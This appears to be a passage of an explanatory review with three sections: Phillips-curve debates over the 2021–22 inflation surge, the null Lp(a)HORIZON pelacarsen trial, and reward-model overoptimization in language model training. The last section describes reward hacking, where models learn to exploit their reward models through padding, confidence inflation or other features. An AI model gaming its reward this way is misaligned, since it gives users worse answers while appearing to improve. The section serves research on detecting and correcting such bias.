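The city evidence has weaknesses too. The government publishes vacancies only by state, so Beaudry and colleagues had to estimate each city's figure from the states it lies in. Errors in these estimates could make a real bend harder to detect, but they can't have destroyed all the information, because cities with tighter labor markets still had clearly higher inflation after the researchers added the fixed effects. The relation was no steeper above θ = 1. Beaudry and colleagues also accept that a bend might exist only at the national level, where city comparisons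 would miss it. That is possible, but Benigno and Eggertsson attribute the bend to employers outbidding each other for scarce workers, which should happen within cities.

### Two explanations that both fit

*Comment on “The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks”* (Hazell, 2024), a response to a paper by Beaudry and colleagues, finds that a flat curve without any bend also predicts the inflation surge closely. Hazell estimated the curve on data from 1984 to mid-2020, before the surge, using household expectations, unemployment and energy prices. When he replaced household expectations with professional forecasts or market prices, the predictions fell about 2 points short throughout 2021.

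So a bent curve from the 1960s and a flat one from the decades before 2020 can both account for the same surge. Economists should be wary of either explanation, since the Phillips curve has often fit past data and then failed. Hazell quotes a description of its history as "one of apparently stable relationships falling apart upon publication."

There are good reasons to prefer household expectations. Firms set prices, so their expectations should matter most, and Hazell points out that most firms employ no forecasters and are run by ordinary people. In recent data, firms' expectations moved more like households' than professionals'. Household forecasts were also more accurate. Beaudry and colleagues found that those in the Michigan survey typically missed actual inflation by 1.3 points from 2018 to 2023, compared with almost 3 points for professional forecasts.

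But a good fit with household expectations doesn't show that they caused the inflation. People often judge inflation by the prices they have just paid for things such as rent, food and gas. If a tight labor market pushed up those prices and expectations rose as a result, expectations would be a step between tightness and inflation, rather than a separate cause that happened to rise at the same time. Holding them fixed in an equation would then remove part of the tight market's effect. Time fixed effects avoid this problem better because they don't require a measure of expectations.

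The 1960s also count in favor of the bend. Beaudry and colleagues found that controlling for expectations did not remove the bend in that decade. They argue that their standard equation does not suit the period because long-run expectations were not stable. Benigno and Eggertsson consider the decade unusually informative because their measures of expectations and supply shocks barely moved while demand grew. Setting the 1960s aside is a serious loss, since it leaves only one other tight period since 1960 to study.

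Hazell raises a different objection to the bend. The government spending packages of late 2020 and early 2021 came to about 13% of a year's output. On generous assumptions about how much spending they caused, a flat curve implies that they raised inflation by about 2.2 points. A curve ten times as steep implies 22 points, far more than the inflation that occurred. This is a useful warning about how steep the curve gets, but it overstates the problem, because the labor market was still slack when the spending began, and by Benigno and Eggertsson's account the first part of the recovery should have had almost no effect on inflation.

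Other economists have not settled the matter. In *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025) say that expectations were never firmly anchored and, together with supply shocks, can explain much of the rise and fall in inflation. Chodorow-Reich (2024) accepts that supply shocks can raise expectations but doubts that this was the main cause of the surge. Hajdini and colleagues call the evidence for a bend in the Phillips curve mixed, and say that even with a bend, the labor market accounts for only part of the inflation in most estimates.

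A combination of the two explanations is quite plausible. *Inflation Expectations and Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve*, a Boston Fed study, found roles for both, although consumer expectations held up better than the bend when the researchers varied the equation. A bend as sharp as Benigno and Eggertsson's looks doubtful so far, mainly because of the city comparisons, but a milder one could easily be real.

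### The cost of bringing inflation down

The two views implied different policies for central banks in 2022. If the curve was steep, modest cooling would be enough to reduce inflation. On Benigno and Eggertsson's estimates, reducing θ from 1.9 to 1 would directly lower inflation by about 2.6 percentage points. Much of the fall in θ could come from firms withdrawing vacancies rather than dismissing workers. In April 2023 they argued that the Federal Reserve could bring inflation down without a significant recession.

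With a flat curve, cooling the labor market does little by itself to lower inflation. At 0.34 points of inflation for each point of unemployment, cutting inflation by 4 points would take almost 12 points of extra unemployment if expectations stayed the same. The central bank would have to persuade people to expect lower inflation. Inflation could then fall with little extra unemployment, but if the bank failed to persuade them, the rise in unemployment could be enormous.

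Inflation fell from mid-2022 without a large rise in unemployment, as Benigno and Eggertsson had forecast, but that doesn't show that their explanation was right. Households' inflation expectations also fell, and a flat curve can explain the fall in inflation through those lower expectations. Hajdini and colleagues credit both stable long-term expectations and easing shortages.

The choice of diagnosis matters more for the next surge. Beaudry and colleagues imagine supply shocks like those of the pandemic hitting when the labor market is slack. A central bank that believed the curve bends might expect inflation to fade and leave interest rates alone. But if expectations had driven the previous surge, inflation could become entrenched while the bank waited.

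Such an episode would also help to separate the two explanations. On the expectations view, a large rise in household expectations with θ well below 1 should produce high inflation, even after the direct effect of the supply shocks had passed. A very tight labor market with stable household expectations should produce a surge in inflation only if the curve bends. Neither combination lasted long in the national data since 2020. Jiang (2025), in *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve*, considers it virtually impossible to separate the slope from expectations with national figures alone, because inflation and expectations rose together.

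An intervention would be better still, because when a central bank changes interest rates for reasons unrelated to the economy, economists can see what a change in demand does to inflation. Central banks try hard not to do this, so such changes are small and give imprecise estimates, as Furlanetto and Lepetit note. Few have come during severe labor shortages. Vacancy counts for individual cities would make regional comparisons more reliable, and a longer record of firms' expectations would help to settle which survey to use. The Cleveland Fed's survey, which Beaudry and colleagues use, goes back only to 2018 and so covers a single surge in inflation.

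## Lowering lipoprotein(a): a null result with two readings

Lipoprotein(a) is a particle in the blood that is more common in people with heart disease. In a trial of more than 8,000 patients, a drug lowered its level by over three quarters but had no detectable effect on heart attacks or strokes. Cardiologists still disagree about what this result means.

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), which the liver makes from the LPA gene. It carries cholesterol, as LDL does, and oxidized fats that promote inflammation. It may also hinder the breakdown of blood clots, though *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* (Moreira, Peres Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this as less consistent.

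*Treatment and prevention of lipoprotein(a)-mediated cardiovascular disease* describes a meta-analysis in which people with 3.5 times as much Lp(a) had a 16% higher risk of coronary heart disease. Healthy habits can't easily explain this, because diet and exercise don't lower Lp(a). A person's level also hardly changes over time. *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction* reports a correlation of 0.96 between two measurements taken about four years apart in 16,017 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

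### The genetic case

Mendelian randomization had counted against a causal role for HDL, but it strongly supported one for Lp(a). *The Lipoprotein(a) Implementation Gap* notes that lifestyle can't influence which versions of the LPA gene people inherit. Heart disease can't either, so neither is likely to explain why people with the versions that raise Lp(a) have more heart attacks.

Researchers get an estimate by dividing one difference by another:

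effect of Lp(a) on risk = (carriers' extra risk) ÷ (carriers' extra Lp(a))

In an invented example, carriers of a genetic variant have 50 mg/dL more Lp(a) than other people and 30% more heart attacks. Each increase in Lp(a) multiplies the risk, so the calculation uses logarithms. Dividing ln(1.3) by 50 gives about 0.005, so every 10 mg/dL of Lp(a) raises the risk by about 5%.

*Lipoprotein(a) as a Causal Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease* reports that each genetically determined doubling of Lp(a) was associated with a 22% higher risk of heart attack in three Danish cohorts with 40,486 people. Another study compared 3,145 people who had coronary disease with 3,352 who did not. Carriers of one LPA variant had 70% higher odds of the disease, and carriers of another had 92% higher odds.

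The division gives a causal effect only under three assumptions. First, the variant has to change Lp(a), which LPA variants clearly do. Second, the variant and heart disease can't share a cause. Ancestry could be one, since Lp(a) levels differ between ancestral groups and other risks may too. Researchers therefore try to compare people of similar ancestry. Third, as in the HDL studies, the variant must affect heart disease only through Lp(a). LPA variants seem unusually likely to meet this assumption because the protein the gene encodes is part of the Lp(a) particle. But people might inherit an LPA variant together with a variant of a neighboring gene that is the actual cause of the heart disease.

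To predict a drug's effect from genetic data, researchers must also assume that lowering Lp(a) at age 60 does as much good as having low Lp(a) from birth, or know how much less good it does. They can't compare the two using genetic data, because the gene variants affect Lp(a) from birth.

### How much lowering seemed to be enough

In 2018, Burgess and colleagues compared Lp(a) with LDL, which has both genetic data and drug trials. They estimated that lowering Lp(a) by 101.5 mg/dL would prevent as much heart disease as lowering LDL by 38.7 mg/dL, according to *Considerations for routinely testing for high lipoprotein(a)*. By Ray's rule, that LDL reduction corresponds to about 22% fewer events. Applying the estimate to a drug assumes that a few years of treatment provide the same share of the lifetime benefit for Lp(a) as for LDL.

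Later estimates were more encouraging. *Molecular, Population, and Clinical Aspects of Lipoprotein(a)* gives 65.7 mg/dL as the reduction needed for the same benefit, but warns that the number depends on how laboratories measure Lp(a). Data from a Copenhagen cohort suggested that lowering Lp(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years might cut events by 20% in people who already have heart disease. In a June lecture, *What’s on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, Blaha (2026) estimated that a 20% cut would require a reduction of 66–90 mg/dL.

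Older drugs couldn't lower Lp(a) by that much. PCSK9 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe to lower LDL, reduce Lp(a) by only 20–30%. In FOURIER, a trial of one of these drugs, patients who started with more Lp(a) seemed to benefit more. But the drug also lowered LDL a lot, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from lowering Lp(a).

Pelacarsen made a better test possible. This short strand of genetic material binds to the RNA copy of LPA and causes the cell to destroy it, so the liver makes less apolipoprotein(a). Steven Nissen, the trial's senior author, said people "uniformly expected" a favorable result, according to CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since in 2025 Daniel Rader still called the benefit of lowering Lp(a) one of the biggest questions in cardiovascular medicine, according to the American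 College of Cardiology's *ALPACA* (2025).

### The Lp(a)HORIZON trial

The Lp(a)HORIZON researchers randomly assigned 8,350 people to monthly injections of pelacarsen or placebo and included 8,322 in the main analysis. All had a previous heart attack, a previous ischemic stroke, or symptoms from narrowed arteries in the limbs, and all had Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL. Nissen presented the results on 7 November 2026. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

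Cardiovascular events were about as common on pelacarsen as on placebo. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports the figures from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Over a median of 4.7 years, 511 of 4,157 patients on pelacarsen (12.3%) died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack, an ischemic stroke or an urgent procedure to open a heart artery, compared with 503 of 4,165 on placebo (12.1%). The hazard ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15).

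Among patients who started with at least 90 mg/dL, the ratio was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15), and the drug did no better in any other subgroup the researchers had chosen in advance. Deaths from all causes were also about equal, at 5.7% on pelacarsen and 5.9% on placebo. Nissen told CNN the trial "wasn't a near miss", and Novartis, which makes pelacarsen, has abandoned it.

To compare this result with the predictions, we need to convert the fall in Lp(a) to mg/dL. After a year, median Lp(a) was 64.4 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233.4 nmol/L on placebo, a difference of 169 nmol/L. No conversion is exact, because nmol/L measures the number of particles, mg/dL measures their mass, and the particles vary in size. The trial's own thresholds imply about 2.1 nmol/L per mg/dL, which makes the difference about 79 mg/dL.

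| Estimate | Lp(a) reduction needed | Expected benefit of that reduction | Predicted benefit of a 79 mg/dL reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess and colleagues | 101.5 mg/dL | 22% fewer events | 18% fewer events |
| Later genetic estimate | 65.7 mg/dL | 22% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Copenhagen cohort | 50 mg/dL | 20% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Blaha's range | 66–90 mg/dL | 20% fewer | 18–23% fewer |

The trial's confidence interval extends only to a 10% reduction, so all these predictions were too high. Some of the gap could be due to patients stopping treatment early, as 35.1% did on pelacarsen and 18.3% did on placebo. But even if the 35.1% had gained nothing from the drug, the most conservative estimate in the table would still predict about 12% fewer events, just outside the interval.

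### Sixty years of exposure and five of treatment

The trial's investigators suggested that lowering Lp(a) for a few years may not bring the benefit of having low Lp(a) for life. Patients were about 60 when they joined, so pelacarsen lowered their Lp(a) for fewer than 5 of roughly 64 years. We can estimate how much this matters from the Danish figure of 22% more heart attacks per doubling of Lp(a).

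Suppose that only the current level of Lp(a) affects risk. Pelacarsen reduced it to 28% of the level on placebo. Since 2 to the power 0.287 is 1.22, the predicted event ratio is

0.28^0.287 = 0.69

which is a 31% reduction. Now suppose instead that risk depends on total exposure, the level of Lp(a) multiplied by the number of years. By the end of the trial, pelacarsen had removed only about 5% of the patients' lifetime exposure, so the ratio is

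0.95^0.287 = 0.985

or 1.5% fewer events. No trial of this size could distinguish that from zero. The same genetic evidence can therefore predict a great success or an apparent failure, depending on how Lp(a) does its damage.

The total-exposure model underestimates how much late treatment helps with LDL. Plaque from LDL builds up over decades, yet drugs that lower LDL prevent heart attacks within a few years. The lifetime explanation therefore requires late treatment to recover a much smaller share of the benefit of lifelong low levels for Lp(a) than for LDL. That is possible, but it would be a little surprising because Lp(a) has an LDL-like core.

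Kausik Ray still thinks Lp(a) causes heart disease, because of the biology and the genetics. In the interview with Campbell, he says it evidently doesn't behave like LDL and may affect how stable plaques are rather than how much plaque there is. But stabilizing existing plaques should help fairly quickly, so this idea alone doesn't explain almost five years without a benefit. It might if, for example, the patients' other treatments had already stabilized their plaques.

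Moreira and colleagues report that an early commentary by Borovac and Belancic suggested Lp(a) may partly be a marker of accumulated injury to the arteries. Injury can't give anyone an LPA variant, so heart disease can't explain why people with these variants have high Lp(a). But a high level could be a marker of damage that Lp(a) did long ago. If so, the suggestion is a version of the lifetime explanation, and Lp(a) could cause heart disease even if lowering it at 60 does little to prevent the disease.

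### Does lowering Lp(a) help only some patients?

Ray also wonders whether treatment works only in people with even higher Lp(a), or only in people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled. The result in patients above 90 mg/dL is evidence against the first idea. Half of the patients started above 235.8 nmol/L, which is already very high, so a threshold would have to be even higher to explain the result.

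The trial is much weaker evidence about people with uncontrolled risks, because it included few of them. Median LDL was 64.6 mg/dL, and 77.6% of patients took high-intensity statins. Novartis described the trial as a test of whether lowering Lp(a) helps on top of such care, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Perhaps Lp(a) does most of its harm in people who smoke or have high LDL or high blood pressure.

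There is some evidence against this. In FOURIER, patients with higher Lp(a) had more coronary events regardless of their LDL. But that association is observational and comes from people who already had heart disease, and damage from decades earlier could explain it. Studies of diabetes after a heart attack have conflicting results. In one, high Lp(a) predicted later events only in patients with diabetes, and in another only in patients without it.

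These defenses of Lp(a) mostly concern background conditions such as age, existing disease and other treatment, rather than extreme values. Pelacarsen lowered the median patient's level to 64.4 nmol/L, which many people have naturally. In a study of 108 people who had had heart attacks, the median six months later was 58 nmol/L. The genetic studies included people with such levels, but those people had not spent 60 years at four times the level before a drug lowered it.

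### A small effect, a harmful drug, or the wrong gene

Lowering Lp(a) might still help a little. The interval includes reductions of up to 10%, and a 10% reduction would prevent about 1 event for every 80 patients treated for almost five years. By a rough calculation, the trial's 1,014 events gave it a 94% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, but a trial would need about 12,000 events for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction. A 5% reduction would still be well short of what the genetic estimates led people to expect.

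Pelacarsen could also have had an off-target effect that cancelled the benefit. To offset the 18% reduction in the table, that effect would have had to raise the event rate by about 24%. Influenza-like reactions affected 31.9% of patients on pelacarsen and 5.8% on placebo, and 19 patients on the drug had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, while none on placebo did. Repeated inflammation might conceivably harm arteries. But serious adverse events were less common on pelacarsen than on placebo (37.3% against 41.1%), and there is no sign of a harm large enough to cancel the benefit.

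If the drug was harmless and timing doesn't matter, the genetic studies may have been wrong about the cause. LPA variants change the size of apolipoprotein(a) as well as the amount of Lp(a), but the size difference can't explain the result by itself. Small versions may be more harmful, but a drug that removes most of the particles should also remove most of their harm, whatever their size. The variants would have to affect risk without acting through the particles, for example through a neighboring gene. Several LPA variants support the same conclusion about Lp(a), but they all lie in one gene, so a neighboring gene could confound the results for all of them. Researchers would then have mistaken the causal structure, as they did with HDL. There is little evidence for this, and the lifetime explanation doesn't require any error in the genetic studies.

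### What the remaining trials could show

Four more outcome trials of drugs that lower Lp(a) were still running in the autumn of 2026. Moreira and colleagues list their designs.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Minimum Lp(a) | Who can join | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN(a)-Outcomes, olpasiran | 7,297 | 200 nmol/L | People who have had a heart attack or a procedure to open a heart artery | March 2028 |
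| ACCLAIM-Lp(a), lepodisiran | 17,300 | 175 nmol/L | People with coronary disease, with or without an earlier event | March 2029 |
| MOVE-Lp(a), muvalaplin | 10,450 | 175 nmol/L | People with an event in the past ten years | Not stated; began September 2025 |
| OCEAN(a)-PreEvent, olpasiran | About 11,000 | 200 nmol/L | People with no earlier heart attack or stroke | October 2031 |

Olpasiran and lepodisiran also act on the RNA copy of LPA, but they use a different kind of molecule and lower Lp(a) by more than 90%. Muvalaplin is a pill that stops apolipoprotein(a) from joining the rest of the particle. The explanations for the pelacarsen result predict different outcomes for the two olpasiran trials:

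| If this explanation is right | OCEAN(a)-Outcomes | OCEAN(a)-PreEvent |
|---|---|---|
| LPA variants cause disease by another route | No benefit | No benefit |
| Total lifetime exposure determines risk | About 2% fewer events | About 2% fewer events |
| Lp(a) matters mainly before a first event | Little or no benefit | Clear benefit |
| Lp(a) matters only when other risks are uncontrolled | Benefit mainly in patients with, say, high LDL | The same |
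| Lowering Lp(a) has a small effect | Perhaps 13% fewer events at most | Similar |
| Pelacarsen had a harmful off-target effect | Clear benefit | Clear benefit |

The 13% is based on the assumption that the benefit grows with the amount of Lp(a) removed. From the same starting level, a 95% reduction removes about a third more than pelacarsen did, which could raise a 10% benefit to 13%. Patients who start with higher Lp(a) might gain slightly more. Deeper lowering alone is unlikely to turn no benefit into a large one, since pelacarsen had already brought more than half of its patients below 75 nmol/L, the level under which the US National Lipid Association considers risk to be lower.

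The first two rows of the table would look identical in practice. People who haven't had a heart attack can still have had high Lp(a) for decades, so a failure in OCEAN(a)-PreEvent wouldn't rule out the lifetime explanation. To test that explanation, researchers might have to treat people from early adulthood and follow them for decades. Neither explanation, though, gives a 60-year-old patient a good reason to take the drug.

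A success in OCEAN(a)-Outcomes would be hard to interpret because olpasiran differs from pelacarsen in its chemistry and in how much it lowers Lp(a), and its trials don't count strokes. Leaving out strokes probably wouldn't have changed pelacarsen's null result, since no individual type of event showed a clear benefit. The new drugs are also unlikely to succeed just by removing more of the particle's oxidized fats, because olpasiran, lepodisiran and pelacarsen reduce these to a similar extent, according to ConsultantLive. If muvalaplin worked too, a problem specific to pelacarsen would become much more plausible.

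ACCLAIM-Lp(a) may give the clearest evidence on timing. It tests the same drug, lepodisiran, in people with and without an earlier event, and the researchers count events the same way in both groups. If lepodisiran helped only the people without an earlier event, differences between drugs couldn't be the reason. The two groups may still differ in age and other treatment, so the researchers would need to check that the difference in benefit remained among patients who were similar in both.

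## Training on a reward model: which failure is it?

After a while, training on a reward model stops improving a language model's answers, and researchers have to explain why.

A reward model is a stand-in for human judgment. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer they chose. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability:

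P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first, and if the first leads by 2 points, the chance is 88%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high scores, since asking people about every answer would cost too much. The score is a proxy for the goal, which is better answers.

Steering pushes a model in one direction chosen by the researcher, while training on a reward model reinforces everything that raises the score, which may include accuracy, tone, formatting and length. When the answers get worse, it is hard to tell which of these caused the decline, or why.

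### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before it does harm. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized against the smaller models. The gold model's score then showed whether the answers had really improved.

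The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the model to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To compare runs, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

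best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the change in gold score relative to the original model. The coefficient α reflects how much the gold score gains from optimization, and β reflects how quickly those gains shrink as d grows. Both depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before the answers got worse.

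Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This accuracy does not show that the formula explains why the curve has its shape.

They suggest an explanation using Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. The proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the start. They attribute this gap, which α captures, to regressional Goodhart, where some of the optimization selects for random error. They attribute the later fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because the answers have moved away from those the reward model learned from.

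Causal Goodhart has no coefficient of its own. Gao and colleagues say that in their experiments it would look much like regressional Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer and better. The reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then write longer answers that are no more informative. The proxy score would rise faster than the gold score, as it would if optimization were selecting for noise.

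They also use answer length as their example of extremal Goodhart. Perhaps longer answers really were better throughout the training data, and the reward model learned to score longer answers higher at any length. So the same feature could fail in either way, and we can't tell from the curve alone which happened.

The gold model makes this harder still because it also learned from human comparisons and may have its own bias toward length. If so, padding an answer would raise the gold score even when people saw no improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

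### A fall without a change of regime

Even the falling part of the curve is weaker evidence of regime breakdown than it seems. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart can't make the gold score fall if quality and error are independent and normally distributed. But it can if the errors are distributed differently.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

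M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is an error. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal. They ask what happens to G among the cases with the highest M, and the answer depends on how common very large errors are. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
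| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy stays a good guide |

In the third row, the goal rises and falls even though no causal relation has changed. Cases with enormous errors get the highest scores, and those errors are as common among bad cases as among good ones.

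This danger can't be detected from the proxy's overall correlation with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the correlation is 0.99 and the errors are heavy-tailed, it may be unwise to be more selective than the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven answers. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their approximation implies that the proxy stays useful until about the top one in 50 billion.

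If a reward model's errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores can't make average quality worse than it was originally, because a better case needs less luck to reach a given score. If quality falls below where it started, either the errors depend on quality or the training has damaged the model in some other way.

This has happened with a goal that can be measured without a gold model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, where the true score is the share of correct final answers. With a standard reward model, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.5% on the GSM8K problem set but fell from 53.3% to 50.1% on another set, MATH. With another reward model, InfoRM, average accuracy on the two sets fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.

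Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for a higher proxy still raises the goal. But in another example, the errors are heavy-tailed and the large ones occur mostly where the goal is low. As the threshold m for the proxy rises, the gap between the average goal and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts that gap to a quarter when b is 3 and to a sixteenth when b is 5. Because thinner tails make the goal fall faster in this example, developers need to know which answers the reward model overrates, as well as how large its errors are, to judge the danger.

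These theorems describe errors but not their causes. An answer that gains points for useless padding and one that gains points for useful detail carried too far would both have a large ξ. Majka and colleagues address causes more directly, distinguishing three structures: ordinary confounding by a shared cause, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. They conclude that a model trained without accounting for causal structure can end up optimizing a proxy that no longer matches the goal. A developer would still have to find out which structure applies to a feature such as length.

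### Is length a bystander or a lever?

If informativeness makes answers both better and longer, adding words alone does nothing for quality. Alternatively, extra words might themselves help readers, but only up to a point. People would tend to choose longer answers in both cases, so telling the two cases apart requires changing an answer's length while keeping everything else the same.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to do this with any feature of an answer. Comparing the scores of existing long and short answers would mix the effect of length with that of everything else that differs between them. They instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer with only the chosen feature changed. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as fixing typos, which is an off-target effect. So they have the model rewrite the new version back again, and compare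 the two rewrites:

effect of length = average of (score of long rewrite − score of short rewrite)

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so the effects of correcting typos should cancel out. This assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

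RATE measures whether length affects the reward model's score. Testing whether length affects quality requires people to judge the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length and four other features, with 100 pairs per feature and three human judgments per pair. Models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features correlated moderately with a reward model's choices (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

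This suggests that reward models give some credit for length that people don't. It is good evidence against padding, but it can't show whether length helps up to some limit, because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only two lengths per question, and finding a limit would take several. The rewriting also didn't always keep the content the same. In their sample question about exercise, the longer answer specifies at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might well want to know.

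A deeper problem with the test is that it holds the content fixed, which removes the main way a longer answer could be better. People rarely want more words for their own sake, but they may want an explanation, an example or a warning, and these take space. The test can show that padding doesn't improve an answer, but not whether a model that writes more will also explain more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a standard benchmark held up.

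### Penalizing length

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, also fell from 56% to 41%. The model also stated more confidence in its answers, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

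Training without the penalty caused none of this, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues think that because the penalty discouraged long answers, training raised the model's score by making it more confident instead. Hedging takes words and reward models tend to favor confident answers, so the penalty and the reward model both discourage hedging.

Another explanation is that the penalty removed words that had helped the model answer correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the model probably hadn't lost the knowledge. The rise in confidence fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, and both may be true. Either way, the penalty had an off-target effect that measuring answer length would not have revealed.

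The effect of length also seems to depend on the task. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that removes the overall relation between score and length. On one set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before it. On mathematics problems, all five models favored longer answers. The correction looked successful in the pooled figure because that figure combined prompts on which length meant different things.

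*One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection too, in recent reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction succeeds, moves the bias elsewhere or makes answers worse. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model. The reward model, the correction and the test results are the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. After training, the correction is a clean success in one case. In the other three, one model improves but gains a new bias, one replaces the old bias with another without improving, and one gets worse.

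Training produces answers unlike those in the test set. Developers can distinguish the four cases by examining what the trained model writes and measuring features they didn't target, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published works on correcting these biases and found none that reported enough to show a clean success. Twelve reported that the trained model had improved, but they didn't track the other features.

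### Reward models built to ignore bystanders

Other methods try to stop the reward model from using bystander features. *CoLD* (2025), for example, estimates how much a step's length in a mathematical solution adds to the step's score, independent of correctness, and subtracts that amount. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets several such features, including length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Both methods require someone to list the bystander features in advance.

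Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to avoid this. It splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail. A third component has to reconstruct the original description from both parts, so that the model can't discard information.

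On mathematics, CausalRM picked the better answer in 70.1% of pairs, against 68.3% for the best alternative. A language model trained on CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy, against 72.5% for the best alternative and 67.8% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar problem sets, the figures were 89.6%, 88.5% and 83.1%. The gains are clear over the standard reward model but small over the best alternative.

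In the most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues created a bystander, a feature that predicted people's choices without influencing them. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase preceded 30% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

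It is less clear why this works. The training procedure removes useful predictors from the non-causal part, but it doesn't identify causes. If length helps predict people's choices, it could still end up in the part that sets the score. The name "causal" describes what Yang and colleagues hope to find in that part, and the phrase experiment is the best evidence that they partly succeeded.

Their evidence on length is weaker. They grouped existing answers by length and found that CausalRM's average score hardly varied between groups, while other reward models gave long solutions lower scores. But they didn't change the length of any answer. Long solutions may belong to harder problems or contain more mistakes, so a good reward model might be right to score them lower. And if length does help up to a point, a reward model that ignores it loses useful information.

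In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward model. They compare its answers with those of the original model to reconstruct the reward it seems to be pursuing, and use a sparse autoencoder to break that reward into features. They then look for features that add unusually large amounts to the reward in known examples of exploitation, and retrain the model with those features removed or penalized.

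For length, they found 22 such features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. These categories describe the problem better than "length" does, because someone can discourage restatement without discouraging explanation. The table compares simpler remedies with the version that penalizes such features. The first two columns come from an experiment with a known gold score, the third from one on length, and the last from one on excessive caution.

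| Method | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Win rate against answers of equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
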